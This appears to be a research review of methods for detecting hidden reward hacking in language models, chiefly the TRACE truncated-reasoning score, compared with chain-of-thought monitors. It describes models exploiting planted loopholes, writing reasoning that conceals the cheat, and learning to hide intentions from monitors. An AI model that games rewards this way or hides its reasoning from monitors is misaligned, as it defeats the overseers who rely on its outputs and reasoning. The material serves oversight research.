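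Researchers still compare other methods against this one. *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (2026) includes it and SCANS among its baselines, and the researchers had to tune the strength of each intervention separately for every model. A developer who adopted either method would probably have to do the same, and would need many more than 128 harmful prompts to check the result.

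## How can reasoning effort reveal hidden reward hacking?

Wang's 2024 papers recommend reading a model's written reply instead of its first-token probabilities. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, with Wang and Nitish Joshi as equal first authors, examines a case where even careful reading fails because the written reasoning hides how the model got its answer.

The paper contrasts the proxy reward used in training with the true reward, which reflects what the designers want but often cannot compute. A model hacks when it earns the proxy reward through a loophole and does poorly on the true reward.

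Reward hacking is explicit if the chain of thought (CoT) shows it. For example, coding agents built on Claude Sonnet 4 looked ahead in a project's history to find the solution to a benchmark problem, and this was visible on a close reading of their reasoning. When the hacking is implicit, the CoT looks like ordinary problem solving, so a CoT monitor, a second model that checks the reasoning for cheating, has little evidence to work with.

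### Planting the loopholes

Real reward hacks aren't labeled, so the team used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 and Llama models on math and programming problems with one of four known loopholes.

| Task | Loophole in the prompt | Loophole in the scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Math | The correct answer stands before the question, disguised as a problem number | Any negative number passes |
| Code | The prompt contains a solution, with an instruction not to use it and to admit cheating if the model does | Any program containing the keyword "else" passes |

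A math question about how many irregular triangles the corners of a cube can form begins with "24.", which looks like a problem number. In its reasoning, the model calculates 16 − 36 = −20, notes that this is clearly incorrect, and then says the right count is 24. A reader might mistake this for honest self-correction. The model uses a simpler trick to exploit the negative-number loophole. On another problem, it works out that n is 22 and then answers −22.

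The team also trained a comparison model on a version of each task without loopholes. It classified a model as hacking only once the model's reward, under the flawed scoring or with the leaked answers, exceeded what the comparison model earned without loopholes.

To label individual responses, the team changed the loophole and checked whether the model still succeeded. For leaked answers, it replaced the correct hint with a wrong one. If the model passed with the right hint and failed with the wrong one, the original response counted as a hack. A model that could have solved the problem alone will also fail this test if it trusts the wrong hint, so the label shows that the model relied on the hint, but not whether it needed to. For flawed scoring, the team rescored the same response with a repaired verifier (the program that checks the answer).

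### Turning early answers into a score

The detection method, TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), assumes that exploiting a loophole takes less work than doing the task. The length of the CoT doesn't reveal this difference in effort. In the team's training runs, it changed in much the same way for hacking and honest models.

TRACE instead measures how much of the CoT the model needs to earn the reward. It cuts the CoT of a finished response at several points and, after each cut, inserts the markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer, so the model has to answer at once. For math, the team sampled five answers at each cut and averaged their proxy rewards. For code, the team sampled one program and scored it by the share of tests passed, or gave it full marks if it triggered the scoring loophole.

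Plotting the average reward against the share of the CoT used gives a curve, and the TRACE score is the area under it. With cuts at shares p₀ = 0 to pₙ = 1 and average rewards r₀ to rₙ, the usual way to approximate that area is

TRACE ≈ Σₖ (pₖ₊₁ − pₖ) × (rₖ + rₖ₊₁) / 2

Take an invented example with cuts at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. A model that copies a leaked answer might earn average rewards of 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1. A model that works the problem out might earn 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. Their scores are

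copying: 0.25 × (0.9 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.975

solving: 0.25 × (0 + 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.8) = 0.325

Both responses end with a correct answer and both may read well. They differ in when the answer became available.

As the threshold for flagging a response, Wang and colleagues use the average TRACE score of the same model before reinforcement learning, assuming that it doesn't hack yet. This earlier model succeeds mostly on the easiest problems, which need little reasoning. If the trained model needs even less reasoning on harder problems, the team takes this as a sign of hacking. With a threshold of 0.5 in the example, TRACE would flag the first response and pass the second.

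Lanham, Chen and colleagues had already forced early answers in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) to check whether a shortened CoT leads to the same answer as the full one, and they summarized the result for a whole model. TRACE instead scores single responses by checking whether the early answer earns the proxy reward. Using the reward matters for the negative-number loophole because a model may answer −3 after one cut and −22 after the next, which are different answers that exploit the same flaw.

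The method requires the proxy reward but not the true one, so a developer who has the scorer used in training can run it without knowing what the loophole is.

### How well it detects planted hacks

The team reports F1 scores, which combine precision P, the share of flagged responses that really are hacks, with recall R, the share of hacks that the detector flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In one experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5-3B on data with leaked answers and then mixed its responses to prompts with and without a leak. On math, TRACE reached an F1 near 1.0, while the CoT monitor levelled off near 0.7. On code, TRACE stayed around 0.6 and the monitor remained below 0.1.

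The monitor's score of 0.7 is probably worse than it sounds, because if half of the responses are hacks, a detector that flags every response already scores 0.67. Wang and colleagues also found that the monitor relied mostly on logical errors in the reasoning, which are only loosely related to cheating. The code result is more surprising, because the team had expected an open hint to make hacks easier for the monitor to detect.

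A real training set would rarely have the same flaw throughout. The team therefore also leaked answers for only about a quarter of the math data, all olympiad problems. In a separate run, it accepted negative numbers on half of the data. The models still learned to hack where they could. TRACE rose above 0.8 in both cases, and the monitor scored lower.

The abstract of *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* reports gains of "over 65%" in math and "over 30%" in code, but the paper never defines them. They don't match the F1 values above, either as percentage points or as relative gains. Going from 0.7 to 1.0 is a gain of 30 points, or 43%, and going from 0.1 to 0.6 is a gain of 50 points, or 500%. For math, a relative gain seems more likely, since a gain of 65 points would require the monitor to score 0.35 or less. This is a guess, so the F1 scores are safer to cite.

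The two detectors also have different information. TRACE can query the model again and use the scorer, while the monitor reads a single response. The monitors were also Qwen2.5 models, with 72 billion parameters for math and 32 billion for code. Larger monitors did better, although going from 14 to 72 billion parameters helped little. Hacks by stronger models were harder for the monitors to detect.

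Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an independent check in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, using a monitor from another developer, OpenAI's GPT-4o. They planted similar loopholes, such as accepting any multiple of 5 as a math answer. They also gave models without any hacking training an open hint that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is X. Each cell gives the monitor's F1, then TRACE's.

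| Setting | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, answer disguised as problem number | 0.622 / 0.902 | 0.588 / 0.850 | 0.602 / 0.937 |
| Math, flawed verifier | 0.602 / 0.908 | 0.620 / 0.842 | 0.622 / 0.940 |
| Math, professor's hint | 0.641 / 0.658 | 0.632 / 0.740 | 0.658 / 0.788 |
| Code, solution in the prompt | 0.384 / 0.658 | 0.215 / 0.608 | 0.244 / 0.600 |
| Code, flawed verifier | 0.522 / 0.738 | 0.376 / 0.614 | 0.472 / 0.688 |
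| Code, professor's hint | 0.627 / 0.626 | 0.586 / 0.625 | 0.601 / 0.604 |

TRACE has a large lead wherever training taught the model to hack, so Wang's main result doesn't depend on a weak monitor. The lead shrinks or disappears with the professor's hint, which the model picks up without having learned to hack. Wang and colleagues had said they had not studied this case thoroughly.

Zhang and colleagues tuned the TRACE threshold on labelled data, so the results in the table don't test Wang's rule of using the untrained model's average as the threshold. For Qwen2.5-3B in math, the table also gives three identical detection scores for TRACE and for a different method based on agreement among sampled answers, which may be a mistake. The results for the other two models support the same conclusion, so it holds even if those scores are wrong.

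### When reading the reasoning is enough

CoT monitors caught some of Wang's planted hacks. In another experiment, the team replaced the leaked answer with a small calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. The more steps the calculation had, the longer the model took to learn the hack, but it always learned it eventually. The 72-billion-parameter monitor could detect the hacks that needed more calculation, because the model had to write down the steps. It missed the plain hint and the negative-number loophole, which require no calculation.

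This is consistent with two 2025 reports, one by Emmons, Jenner and colleagues and one by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Both groups argue that a CoT remains informative when the model needs it to succeed.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) show a gap in this argument in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They gave models hard diagnosis problems and kept the cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning first. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of these correct answers, yet the CoT almost never mentioned that influence. The model needed the reasoning for the diagnosis as a whole, but could apparently take sex into account without writing about it. In Wang's experiment, the model needed the written steps to use the loophole itself, which is a much better situation for a monitor.

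TRACE would probably miss this kind of influence too. The model can't reach the diagnosis until it has done most of its reasoning, so early answers would get little reward and the score would stay low.

The question has practical weight, since Bürger and colleagues write that frontier AI labs already use CoT monitoring to detect misbehavior.

### Can TRACE find a loophole nobody knows about?

Wang and colleagues also claim that TRACE can discover unknown loopholes. They used a standard clustering algorithm to sort responses into two groups by TRACE score alone, then showed samples from both groups to a language model. The model correctly reported that one group had the answer in place of the problem number. It didn't find the loophole when they grouped the responses by the CoT monitor's verdicts instead.

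The paper's appendix weakens this claim considerably. The language model was told in its prompt that the data contains hacking cases and that these typically have hints at the beginning of the question. This describes the planted loophole, so the model only had to decide which group matched the description.

If the language model received the same prompt with the monitor's groups, the TRACE scores separated the cases well enough to reveal the hints, but the monitor's verdicts did not. A developer who suspects a particular kind of leak could still use TRACE to locate it. Showing that TRACE can find a loophole nobody has described would require a test with a neutral prompt, preferably with a loophole planted by someone else. The team expects flaws in real data to be subtler and harder to extract.

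### Where a high score can mislead

MCML's May 2026 article for the general public says the work aims to judge AI systems by how they reach their answers as well as by the answers themselves. The article oversimplifies when it says that a model which can answer correctly early on "likely relied on a shortcut", because an early correct answer has several innocent explanations.

A model can get a high TRACE score without exploiting a loophole. If a problem is easy enough to solve without written steps, the model will do well wherever its reasoning is cut off. Questions with few possible answers cause similar trouble. Wang and colleagues saw models rely less on their CoT after training on multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles, probably because they could guess. Overthinking also raises the score, because the model keeps writing long after it has found the answer. The team suggests measuring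 this inflation on clean questions and adjusting the threshold, but did not try it.

The threshold can also be too high. If the untrained model already exploits hints, its average score is higher, so later hacks look normal by comparison. The baseline could instead come from a small set of examples believed to be free of loopholes, but the team also left this for later work.

Some models write no chain of thought to truncate. With the "else" loophole, Qwen2.5-1.5B stopped writing one, so the team had to drop the model from that comparison. The same problem would arise with models that reason in internal vectors instead of words.

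### Doing without the scorer

TRACE needs a scorer, which may not exist once a model is in use. *Self-Commitment Latency* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares early answers with the model's own final answer. The method cuts the CoT every 30 tokens, forces five answers at each cut, and records how early at least four of the five match the final answer.

They tested this on 50 school-level math problems from the benchmark GSM8K, each with and without the line "Hint: the answer is X". The model typically committed to its answer after 73% of its chain of thought without the hint, and after 3% with it. The AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen response without a hint commits later than a randomly chosen one with a hint, was 0.878, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. On the 40 problems that the model solved both with and without the hint, the AUROC rose to 0.931,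 so the probe isn't merely detecting wrong answers.

The result is encouraging but narrow, because it comes from one small model and open hints, and the team didn't train any model to hack. The label also records only that a hint was present, so the model may have solved some of those problems without using the hint.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the scorer differently. After each reasoning step, they make the model answer and measure how concentrated its probabilities are for the answer's first token. This method again uses first-token probabilities, but at a point where the model has to begin its answer. Their detector matched TRACE in math and did better in code, and it took 0.2 to 0.4 seconds per response, compared with about 4 seconds for TRACE. For a developer who wants to check every response during training, that speed may matter more than a few points of F1.

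### Later detectors and the problem of training against them

Wang's TRACE score is unrelated to the TRACE benchmark in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026), which has 517 coding sessions, about half of them containing reward hacks. The "TRACE" results in *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) are from this benchmark. That paper tests language models that read transcripts, and mentions Wang's method only as a different approach.

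*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) doesn't compare its detector with Wang's method either. The detector reads a coding model's internal activations while the model writes code. It is still relevant here because of what happened when the team used it in training.

Wang and colleagues advise caution about penalizing the responses that TRACE flags. Earlier work had found that models trained against a CoT monitor learned to hide their intentions from it. Wang and colleagues expect something similar with TRACE, though they did not test this. A model could learn to exploit the loophole only after its full CoT, so that early answers get no reward and the TRACE score stays low.

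HackTrace shows that this outcome isn't inevitable for every detector. With a strong penalty, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the detector remained accurate as the model changed. But the experiment used one 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems, and the detector reads activations, which may be harder for a model to disguise than the timing of its answers. Until someone trains a model against the TRACE score, it is safer to keep the score out of the reward and run it as a separate check.
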